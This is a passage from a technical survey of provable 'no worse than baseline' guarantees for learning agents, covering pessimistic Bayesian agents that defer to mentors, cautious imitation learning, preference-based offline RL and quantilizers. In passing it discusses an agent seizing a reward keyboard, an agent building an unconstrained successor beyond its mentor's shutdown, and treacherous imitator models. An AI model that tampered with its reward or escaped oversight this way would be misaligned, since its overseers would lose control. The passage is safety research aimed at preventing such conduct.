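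The advisor must also never make a fatal mistake. The agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe, so if the advisor entered a trap once in a thousand visits, the agent would consider that trap safe to enter. According to the same post, its version of this requirement is unrealistic for humans, so the method can't model using AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't already avoid. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make fatal mistakes. Their agent then takes on the mentor's risk plus a small addition, which is a weaker guarantee but one that can hold with a human mentor.

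*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) replaces the advisor with roll-outs. The learner specifies a policy and requests a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. Over T steps, the learner's regret grows as √T, and the roll-outs contain only about log T steps in total. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 and 14 roll-out steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that both bounds contain a parameter for how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case this parameter makes both bounds linear in T. Roll-outs also require a way to run the policy without suffering the consequences, so they suit a task with an accurate simulator better than one with a human expert.

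The agent in *When to Ask for Help* learns from experience to detect and avoid irreversible states in simulated control tasks, and it asks for an intervention if it enters one. It needed less training and fewer interventions than existing methods. But "irreversible" there means that the agent cannot get out by itself, and a person can still free it. If nobody can undo a mistake, the agent has to ask for help before it acts.

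## Bayesian agents that hand over control in new situations

Plaut and colleagues' agent judges whether a state is familiar by its distance from remembered states, so the designer has to supply a distance measure that reflects danger. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and their co-authors designed agents that need no such measure. Each agent starts with a very broad set of hypotheses, such as all the computer programs that could produce what it observes. It acts only when the hypotheses that still fit the data give it enough confidence, and otherwise hands over control to a mentor. The environment may depend on the whole history and need never return to the same state.

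The designer gives each hypothesis a prior weight, the agent's initial probability that the hypothesis is true, and the agent updates these probabilities as data arrive. A common choice is to give a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. If the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, its weight w is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Many of the bounds depend on w.

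### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reward-seeking agent that considers its models of the world from most to least probable, stopping when their total probability exceeds β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return among those models. Raising β adds less probable models and makes the agent more cautious.

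Maximizing the worst-case return does not by itself ensure that an agent matches its baseline, so Cohen and Hutter add a rule for deferring to the mentor. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and computes the return that mentor would get in that world. If this return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, the mentor picks the action. The mentor also picks the action when no policy has a worst-case return above zero, the lowest possible value.

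Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the chance of deferring falls to zero. They give no rate for either. The comparison starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so an agent stuck in Hell would still satisfy the guarantee. Protection against Hell depends on a second theorem, which rules out unprecedented events.

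An event here is anything that a program can detect from the history, up to and including the latest action, within set limits on time and memory. For any such event E, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Only the mentor can do that.

To see why, we can construct a pessimistic model that matches the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can separate them, and the ratio of the pessimistic model's probability to the true model's stays fixed at c. While the pessimistic model is in the agent's set, an action that causes E has a worst-case return of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action, or defers if every action is worth zero. The argument fails only if the true model's probability drops so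 far that the pessimistic model leaves the set, which is unlikely when β is close enough to 1.

The designer does not have to define harm, as long as some program within the limits could recognize it and the mentor would not cause it. But β has to be extremely close to 1. If w is 2^(−100) and c is 2^(−20), a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model. If that probability reached one half, 1 − β could be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

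They also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with the reward. Suppose the data fit two hypotheses: the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, or whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both plausible expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would not be satisfied.

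### Who takes the last step

The pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2, so it averages 0.75 per step. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is, so it averages more than the mentor.

This example also shows a gap in the ban. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour heads. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but Cohen and Hutter show that it is certain to happen when the agent is in charge. If β is high enough for the ban to cover E, the agent is very unlikely to make the choice that triggers it. The agent must then usually bring the observer to one choice away from 99% certainty and defer, leaving the mentor's fair toss to trigger E.

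The theorem therefore attributes an event to whoever acted last, and a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might complete one that the agent had set up. Cohen notes in a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020) that "an action that will probably lead to E" is itself an event, and the designer can ban that instead. But a program may need far more time to recognize such an action than to recognize E, so the theorem may not cover it.

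### Imitating only where the models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to an agent that copies a demonstrator and needs no reward. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a driver a 0.7 probability of braking and 0.3 of steering, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.4, steers with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.3.

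A model is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, that model stays plausible throughout. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action by itself than the demonstrator would be. At each step, the imitator asks the demonstrator to supply the action with probability θ, so the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator.

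The imitator can therefore make an event more likely only through steps where it might ask, and these become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ s, where s = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

and A is the number of actions. The imitator may go on asking forever, but less and less often.

Their main theorem concerns events that the demonstrator makes unlikely. Let p be the probability of an event within t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Write M for (t²s)^(1/3) and x for M³/(27p). If the environment responds the same way to an action whoever chose it, the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true model stays plausible, is at most

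( M / [ log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)) ] )³

When p is very small, the bound is roughly (M / log(1/p))³. It approaches zero as p does, so an event that the demonstrator would never cause stays impossible as long as the true model is plausible. The proof doesn't assume any limit on how bad the event might be. However, the bound falls slowly. It drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about e^(−M), and M is usually enormous.

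The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the performance Cohen and colleagues observed in their own test. In the test, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four yes-or-no features at random with probabilities that suit each client. A client quits when the recommendations become 100 times more probable under some wrong set of probabilities. The imitator considers about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps with roughly 12,300 recommendations, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If every model starts with equal weight, M is about 6 × 10¹⁹, so the theorem covers only events with a probability below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

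The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. And it requires α to be well below a prior weight that the designer can only estimate.

In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Suppose many wrong models each match the demonstrator except at one critical decision, which is different for each model. Every answer then eliminates only one of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pressed this point in the discussion under michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought that ordinary data would eliminate at least half of the wrong models at a time, at least at first. The number of questions would then grow only in proportion to log(1/w).

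Cohen also expected the true model to be simpler than a treacherous one, which has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program's parts are not always simpler than the whole. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the true one took 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one. By his argument, the number of questions would then be proportional to 2^100, which is unworkable. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, later examined six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, including one of Christiano's, and explained why they think these arguments are mistaken.

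### Golden Handcuffs

A reward-seeking agent can also become cautious without planning for the worst case. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximizes its average return over all its hypotheses. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, a very large loss that never actually occurs. Once the agent is used to good rewards, trying something new can improve them only slightly and, under its prior, risks that loss.

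The agent computes its predicted value, which is the highest average discounted reward it expects from any policy. This lies between −L and 1. Control then passes as follows:

1. If the predicted value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / [6(1 − γ)] steps.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that it expects to earn the most.

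The random takeovers, called rollouts, let the agent learn what its mentors can do. Over time they become rarer but last longer. With γ = 0.99, a rollout at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the gap between rollouts averages about 100 steps, so a mentor acts about 70% of the time. That share falls to 26% at a billion steps and 4% at a trillion.

The safety theorem uses the length in bits, K, of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether an event E has just happened. If

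L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a constant that Ebtekar and Cohen leave unspecified, then the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does.

The proof relies on a broad prior, which includes worlds that behave as expected until a K-bit program detects E, and then give a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent sees before E can count against these worlds. Immediately after E, the agent must therefore give permanent loss a probability of at least about 2^(−K), or about one in a million if K is 20. With L at about two million, the possible loss lowers the predicted value by 2, from at most 1 to at most −1. The optimizer acts only when the predicted value is above −1, and its best action keeps it above −1, so that action cannot trigger E.

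Unlike Cohen and Hutter's ban, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on w. The argument uses only the form of the prior, so it would hold even if the true environment were not among the hypotheses. If a short program can describe each mentor, which is unlikely for human mentors, the designer can let E be "an action that no mentor would take", and the agent will never take such an action.

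### Keeping up with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen's other theorem limits the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward falls short of the best mentor's by at least ε. For any ε > 0, the expected number of such steps up to T grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The theorem covers every mentor with a non-negligible chance of being selected for a rollout, and it assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

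The exponent comes from a trade-off, since rarer rollouts would use fewer steps but allow larger errors about the mentors. Because the true environment has weight w, the squared errors in the agent's predictions of its own future add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole run. That future includes a rollout with probability t^(−1/3), so any wrong belief about a mentor also affects these predictions, reduced by that factor. Squared errors about the mentor can therefore add up to about T^(2/3) · ln(1/w). The rollouts also use about T^(2/3) steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Once the agent predicts its mentors well, it chooses its own plan only if it expects the plan to do at least as well as they would.

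Like Cohen and Hutter's result, the theorem does not count the loss from having entered a trap. It is also very weak for runs of realistic length. With a single mentor, γ = 0.99, L = 2^20 and a 100-bit environment, the bound on the total squared shortfall is no better than the trivial one until the run reaches about 3 × 10⁴³ steps.

### The price of a ban

Blocking an event that takes K bits to describe requires L to be at least about 2^K, and a larger L makes the agent hand over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the predicted value is −1 or less is at most

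[L / (1 − γ)] · ln(1/w)

The predicted value can fall that low only if the agent gives the loss a discounted probability of at least 1/L. The loss never occurs, so each false alarm makes the hypotheses that predicted it less probable. Over the whole run, the discounted probabilities the agent gives to these false alarms add up to at most ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), so the agent hands over control at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) times.

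If K is 20, L is about a million. With γ = 0.99 and a 100-bit environment, the upper bound is about 7 billion steps, or 230 years at one step per second. This leaves out the factor 2^C, which would raise the bound, but the agent might hand over far less often than the bound allows.

Some handovers are unavoidable, because everything is new at the start. The theorem also limits events that have happened before. The optimizer can trigger E for the nth time only if n · log²(n + 1), with the logarithm in base 2, exceeds about L/2^K. Suppose E is "another step has passed", which takes almost no bits to describe. If L is 2^20 and we ignore the constants, the mentors must take roughly the first 6,500 steps.

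Each extra bit in the description of E doubles both L and the ceiling. Only about a million programs are 20 bits long, and one that recognizes serious harm to people would surely be much longer. At 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence of text, L would have to be around 10³⁰¹.

### Good events that have never happened

A ban on simple new events blocks good ones as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent may not be able to achieve results that need better performance than any mentor can achieve. The length of an event's description has little to do with whether it is harmful, so a given L could block a valuable discovery that is easy to describe and allow a disaster that is hard to describe.

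The agent can still outperform its mentors by choosing better among things they already do, as in the coin example. Cohen and Hutter argue that there is a lot of room for this. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to use any pattern that the evidence makes 99% certain, and they think people very often miss such patterns. But their safety theorem can require 1 − β to be billionths or far less, and many useful patterns will not be that certain. Cohen concedes in his 2020 post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Rohin Shah adds that the agent may end up always deferring, which would make it useless.

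A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, proposes limiting the caution to chosen questions. For example, a designer with a dataset of truths and lies could make an agent pessimistic about whether it is lying and neutral about everything else. The post also argues that an overly pessimistic agent fails gracefully, because it only does too little. Limiting the caution would probably make the agent more useful, but the designer would again have to say which harms matter, and the original ban was attractive because it avoided that.

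Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that they are safe. The mentors would have to be safe in any situation the agent might leave them in, and Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers still need to study how feasible this is.

Their agent is also not computable, because no procedure can average over all programs. Cohen and Hutter's version, which limits the time and memory of each hypothesis, is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the same reasoning. But the proof holds only if the agent gives enough weight to worlds in which disaster follows a new event, and an ordinary network might not.

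Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then take over the original agent and shut it down but would have no power over the successor. Building a successor is an event, so a large enough L would prevent the optimizer from doing it before a mentor did, but only if a short enough program could recognize a successor.

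## Learning the reward from human comparisons

An intensive-care doctor would struggle to assign a numerical reward to every drug and dose but can often judge which of two courses of treatment went better. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to learn the reward from comparisons. Methods such as SPIBB and ATAC need records that already contain rewards. An agent that estimates the reward from people's judgments can be wrong about both which outcomes are good and what its actions will do. It can still have a "no worse" guarantee if the designer has the right model of how people make these judgments.

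### Differences without a level

Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a judgment as a noisy reading of a difference in reward. If r(τ) is the total reward of a run τ, a rater prefers run τ₁ to run τ₀ with probability

σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Two runs with equal rewards each win half the time. A run wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. The difference in reward equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' chances of winning.

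Adding 100 to every run's reward changes none of these probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine the level of the reward. The ambiguity is larger when raters compare two answers to the same prompt, as they do for language models, because a different constant could then be added for each prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The comparisons therefore don't determine any policy's return.

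The gain over a reference policy, J(π) − J(reference), doesn't have this problem because both policies face the same prompts, so the constants cancel. They also cancel in regret against the optimal policy, but using a reference has a further advantage, since an agent that copies the reference has a gain of exactly zero, whatever the reward is.

### The best worst-case gain

FREEHAND, a method from Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, builds on this. It starts from recorded pairs of runs with a judgment on each pair, and in its basic version the designer knows how the environment works. The method has three steps:

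1. Find the reward that makes the recorded judgments most probable.
2. Keep every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best one.
3. Choose the policy that solves

max over policies, min over kept rewards, of [ J(policy) − J(reference) ]

Petrik and colleagues' argument, with plausible rewards in place of plausible environments, shows that the chosen policy is no worse than the reference. The reference scores zero under every reward, so if it is one of the available policies, the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least zero. If the true reward is among those kept, the chosen policy's true gain over the reference is at least that worst-case score.

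ATAC also subtracts the baseline's return. Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance superficial because their reason is different. They subtract the reference's return because comparisons measure only differences. The subtraction still gives both methods the same protection.

Their paper reaches the result through a more general bound. For any target policy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(agent) ≤ C · κ · √(c · log(M/δ) / n)

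Here n is the number of comparisons, M measures the size of the set of candidate rewards, κ depends on the range of rewards, and c is a constant. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value, over all candidate rewards, of

(error in the target's gain over the reference) / (typical error in the recorded pairs)

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, and C is set to zero if the largest ratio is negative. When the target is the reference, every candidate correctly gives it a gain of zero, so the numerator and C are both zero and the bound becomes J(agent) ≥ J(reference). This holds even with very few comparisons, because the number of comparisons affects only how far the agent can safely depart from the reference.

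The reference must be something a policy can do. Suppose a designer uses only the recorded runs that ended well as the reference. Some of those runs were lucky, and no policy can be lucky every time, so every available policy may have a negative worst case. If the designer has only recordings of the reference, averaging over n runs also adds a small error that shrinks like √(log(1/δ)/n), so the guarantee holds only to within a tolerance.

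### A coin toss between two actions

Suppose a task consists of one choice between actions A and B, and the baseline picks by tossing a fair coin. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. An agent that takes A with probability p earns (p − ½) · d more reward than the baseline on average.

The set of kept rewards is now an interval of values for d. A log-likelihood margin of about 1.92 makes it close to the usual 95% confidence interval. If the interval contains both positive and negative values, the agent keeps tossing the coin, because leaning towards A loses if d is negative and leaning towards B loses if d is positive. If the whole interval is above zero, the agent always takes A, and its guaranteed gain is half the interval's lower end.

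| Comparisons won by A | 95% interval for d | Agent's choice | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | −0.49 to 1.30 | Coin toss | 0 |
| 59 of 100 | −0.03 to 0.76 | Coin toss | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.005 to 0.81 | Always A | 0.003 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.53 | Always A | 0.14 |

The share of wins is 60% in three of the four rows, which differ only in the number of comparisons. The rule is abrupt, since one extra win can switch the agent from a coin toss to always choosing A, but its mistakes are usually small. If A is very slightly worse than B, A wins 60 or more of 100 comparisons about 3% of the time, and the agent loses almost nothing by switching. If A is bad enough to lose 55% of comparisons, the chance of wrongly switching to A falls to about 0.2%.

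Caution can also make the agent miss an improvement. If raters truly prefer A 60% of the time, the agent has only a little more than a 50% chance of switching to A after 100 comparisons. It needs about 270 comparisons for a 90% chance.

Maximizing the worst-case return instead would not work here. Rewards cannot be negative, and 12 wins out of 20 is consistent with both actions being worth zero. Every policy therefore has a worst-case return of zero, so the baseline and always taking B are tied under this rule.

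### Beating the reference takes coverage

To compete with a policy better than the reference, the agent needs comparisons that are informative about that policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that when people judge whole runs, it is not enough for the data to include each of that policy's actions reasonably often at each step, although this often suffices in ordinary offline learning.

A task with two steps shows why. Suppose the recorded runs are all either A then B or B then A, and raters like them equally. Each action appears in half of the runs at each step. The tie implies that choosing A instead of B changes the reward by the same amount at both steps, but not whether that change is good or bad. A then A could therefore be better than every recorded run and B then B worse, or the reverse, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which. FREEHAND would still be no worse than the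 baseline, but it could not guarantee any improvement.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how well the baseline covers whole runs, which can be exponentially worse than how well it covers single steps. Suppose the baseline tosses a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the target always takes the first action. The target is only twice as likely as the baseline to take that action at any step, but only about one in a million of the baseline's runs matches the target's run. If the reward could be any function of the run, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to this million-fold ratio. A reward built from a few known features needs far fewer comparisons, because other runs then provide evidence about the target's run.

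The number of comparisons needed also depends on the range of rewards. When one run is much better than another, it wins nearly every comparison, so the comparisons give little information about how much better it is. The factor κ measures this effect, and is about 5 if total rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with κ², so the wider range needs nearly 900 times as many. The guarantee against the reference does not involve κ.

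Raters can instead compare single actions, and the data then needs to cover only the states and actions at each step. The analysis assumes that raters judge an action by how well things would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards, which is hard for a rater who has never seen optimal behaviour.

A designer who can still collect judgments can choose which runs or answers to compare, but a poor choice can leave the agent worse than its reference. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study a case with three actions worth 1, 0 and 0. The reference picks at random and earns 1/3 on average. An earlier method, VPO, favors actions that might do much better than a fixed comparison policy, but it draws both answers for each comparison from its current policy. Suppose the comparison policy always takes the good action. If the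 agent misses that action at the start, it keeps comparing the two bad ones, which gives no evidence of how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, the agent can earn almost nothing for about 11,000 rounds when the maximum reward is 1 and the penalty for drifting from the reference has a weight of 0.1.

Comparing new answers with the reference's answers avoids this problem. Li and Yan show that it can still be inefficient when the reference is poor, because the new answer wins almost every time and the agent learns little about which good answer is best. Their aim is to find the best policy, so they prefer to compare the current policy with the previous one. For a "no worse" guarantee, however, a long series of wins against the reference is the right evidence.

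### Posteriors over rewards

Bayesian methods replace the set of kept rewards with a posterior, which gives each reward a probability in light of the data. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample rewards from a posterior based on demonstrations. For each sample, they compute how far a policy falls short of the optimal policy for that reward, then sort the shortfalls. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest shortfall is a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95th percentile of the shortfall under the posterior. This also bounds regret against the demonstrator, because the optimal policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, but the bound is loose if the demonstrator is far from optimal.

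Each sample requires solving the whole task again. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with Bayesian REX, which applies the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between demonstrations. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features learned by a neural network, so testing a candidate reward takes only simple arithmetic. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. In five Atari games, agents trained on the posterior mean reward scored higher than the best of the 12 demonstrations, although the comparisons came from the true game scores, not from people.

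Bayesian REX also gives a lower bound on a policy's return, the 5th percentile over the posterior. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted return because its games lasted so long. But its lower bound was −1,557, well below the bounds of the policies that played properly. In Breakout, the bound gave the wrong ranking. A policy that never released the ball had a bound of 1, while one that scored 401 had a bound of −370, probably because no demonstration had scored above 32. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run from each policy, the bounds became −13.5 and 289.

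These are bounds on return, not on the gain over the demonstrator. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make that comparison with a method called BROIL. For each sampled reward, it subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's. It then maximizes

λ · (average gain) + (1 − λ) · (average gain in the worst 5% of the posterior)

The demonstrator scores zero under every reward, as in FREEHAND. So if λ is 0 and the agent can copy the demonstrator, the chosen policy's average gain in the worst 5% is at least zero, which means the posterior probability that the policy is worse than the demonstrator is at most 5%. In the coin-toss example, this rule is slightly stricter than the interval and needs about 61 wins out of 100.

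Raising λ weakens this protection. Suppose a policy gains 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 5 with probability 0.1. Its average gain is 1.3, and its average in the worst 5% of cases is −5. With λ = 0.9 it scores 0.67, which is better than copying the demonstrator, although it has a 10% chance of doing much worse than the demonstrator.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a grid of white and red cells, with a demonstration that crossed only white ones. With λ = 0, the agent avoided red cells. A version that maximized the worst-case return took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be penalized too. When the designer knows how the environment works, BROIL is a linear program, and a laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. The original version learned its posterior from demonstrations. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation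 Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous environments and to learning from comparisons.

A 5% risk means different things in BROIL and FREEHAND. FREEHAND's limit applies to any true reward among the candidates, and the 5% is the share of datasets for which that limit can fail. BROIL's 5% is a probability under the agent's beliefs, so it depends on the prior. The BROIL paper states that the method does not guarantee safety.

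### Finding the worst reward

FREEHAND's third step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on which rewards to keep with a penalty. Each policy's score is then

min over rewards, of [ J(policy) − J(reference) + λ · misfit(r) ]

where the misfit is how far the reward's average log-likelihood falls below the best one. The argument still works, with a tolerance. The reference scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero, and its true gain is at least −λ times the misfit of the true reward. In the coin-toss example, that misfit is below 0.002 in about 95% of samples of 1,000 comparisons.

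The argument works for any policy with a score of at least zero, even if it isn't the best one, but it requires finding the worst reward for that policy. If the search for that reward stops too early, the score is too high, and the agent may adopt a policy worse than the reference. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a game between a policy and a model and prove a bound on the data needed without constructing the set of plausible rewards. Their algorithm performed about as well as the leading methods on continuous control tasks.

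Chen and colleagues describe the offline version of VPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons and so avoids a separate search. In effect, it selects a reward that fits the data but allows only a small gain over a chosen comparison policy. This adds a term that pulls the agent towards that policy.

Developers of language models often train several reward models and penalize answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula. For small groups of models, they recommend the approximation

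average reward − variance/(2β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. They warn that the variance must reflect real uncertainty, and that an ordinary reward model supplies only a single number.

When applied to raw rewards, this approximation can also count a difference in the models' overall reward levels as uncertainty. Suppose two models both rate answer A above answer B, but one gives them rewards of 1 and 0 and the other gives them 13 and 10. A then has an average of 7 and a variance of 36, while B has an average of 5 and a variance of 25. With β = 1, A scores −11 and B scores −7.5, so the approximation selects B. The exact formula would select A, and so would the approximation if the designer first subtracted each model's average reward for the reference policy's answers.

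Pessimism may be unnecessary if the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is strong enough. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that an agent can act on its best estimate when the objective is reward minus a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the reference policy's. The reference policy's own penalty is zero, so an agent within ε of the best possible objective earns at least the reference's reward minus ε. However, one of their bounds, for preferences scaled from 0 to 1, contains the factor e^(1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. This factor is about 150 when β is 0.2 and about 5 × 10²¹ when β is 0.02.

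### Unknown environments

The short proof assumed that the designer could calculate any policy's return once the reward was given. This is reasonable for a language model that writes a single answer, because each new word is simply added to the text. But a hospital has to estimate how patients respond to treatment.

FREEHAND's version for unknown environments keeps a set of plausible environments as well as a set of rewards. It calculates the new policy's return in the worst of these environments but takes the reference's return from recorded runs in the real one. The reference no longer scores exactly zero, because its return in a plausible but wrong environment can be lower than its recorded return. The theorem therefore has an extra error term that does not vanish when the target is the reference. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a task with 20 steps needs about 4 million recorded pairs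 to reduce that term to 1% of the maximum reward.

A designer who knows the reference policy itself can restore the exact result by calculating both policies' returns in the same plausible environment, as ARMOR does. The reference then scores zero for every combination of reward and environment. The result requires the true environment to be in the set of plausible environments, and the search for the worst case becomes even harder.

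More human comparisons cannot make up for poor knowledge of the environment. Pace and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one, and their bound has two parts. One part shrinks as the number of recorded transitions grows, and the other shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. In their method, people compare runs simulated in a learned model of the environment, which can make each comparison more informative but does not change the error in that model.

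### When raters do not fit the model

All of these guarantees assume that raters' judgments follow the chosen model with the true reward, though some departures from this assumption do little harm. If raters are noisier than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the coin-toss agent underestimates the size of d, but with enough data it still gets the sign right as long as raters choose the better action more than half the time.

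A consistent bias is much worse. Suppose action A is worse than B by 0.2, but raters like its longer answers, which adds 0.5 to its log-odds of winning a comparison. A then wins about 57% of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the agent has roughly a 10% chance of switching to A. With 1,000, it is almost certain to switch and then earns 0.1 less than the baseline each time. More data makes this failure more likely because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. Pessimism gives no protection because the true reward is no longer among the candidates the agent keeps. The same problem arises when the candidates never included the true reward.

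Repeated answers from one person may not be independent, which can also make the interval too narrow. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual training method discards information by recording a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence as the same win. They recommend keeping the confidence ratings.

People's preferences may not fit any reward. Raters might usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no assignment of rewards can produce. The analysis of KL penalties by Wu and colleagues also covers this case by treating training as a game in which two policies compete for the rater's preference. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference on average. This "no worse" guarantee needs neither a reward nor the Bradley–Terry model. But it measures performance by the raters' approval instead of the return, so an answer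 that wins only because it is longer counts as an improvement.

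## Limits on departure from the baseline when the reward is wrong

A learned reward can mislead even a pessimistic agent if raters share a bias. A designer who expects such errors can instead limit how far the agent departs from the baseline. Designers usually check a reward against ordinary behaviour, so its worst errors probably lie in situations the baseline seldom reaches. An agent that rarely enters those situations cannot lose much there, though the limit on its losses depends on how the designer measures departure.

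### Two measures of departure

Let P(x) be the probability that the agent does x and Q(x) the probability that the baseline does, where x can be an action, a whole answer, or a pair of state and action. The two usual measures are the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[ P(x)/Q(x) ]

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · [ P(x)/Q(x) ] − 1 = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x)

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both zero when the agent copies the baseline and infinite when it does something the baseline never does. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalizes the agent much more for taking a rare action far more often than the baseline does. Suppose the baseline takes some action once in a million times and the agent takes it once in a hundred. The ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2, so the chi-squared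 divergence is about 100 and the KL divergence is about 0.08. A KL limit of 0.1 would permit this agent, while a chi-squared limit of 0.1 would allow the action only about once in 3,000 times.

### Quantilizers

The simplest method limits the ratio directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A q-quantilizer sorts the baseline's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it discards the bottom 99% of the baseline's behaviour, and each remaining action becomes 100 times as likely as under the baseline.

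Let c(a) be a hidden cost of action a, which the proxy omits. If c is never negative, then since P(a) is at most Q(a)/q for every action,

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(a) · c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's, however cost is defined. One of MIRI's examples is an agent that trades shares for profit and ignores the risk of crashing the market. If one in a million of the baseline's trades would cause a crash, at most one in 10,000 of a 0.01-quantilizer's trades would.

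No strategy with the same protection earns a higher proxy reward than a quantilizer. All the harm could come from a single action, so the strategy must keep each action's probability within 1/q times the baseline's. Under that limit, a strategy earns the most proxy reward by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as allowed until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

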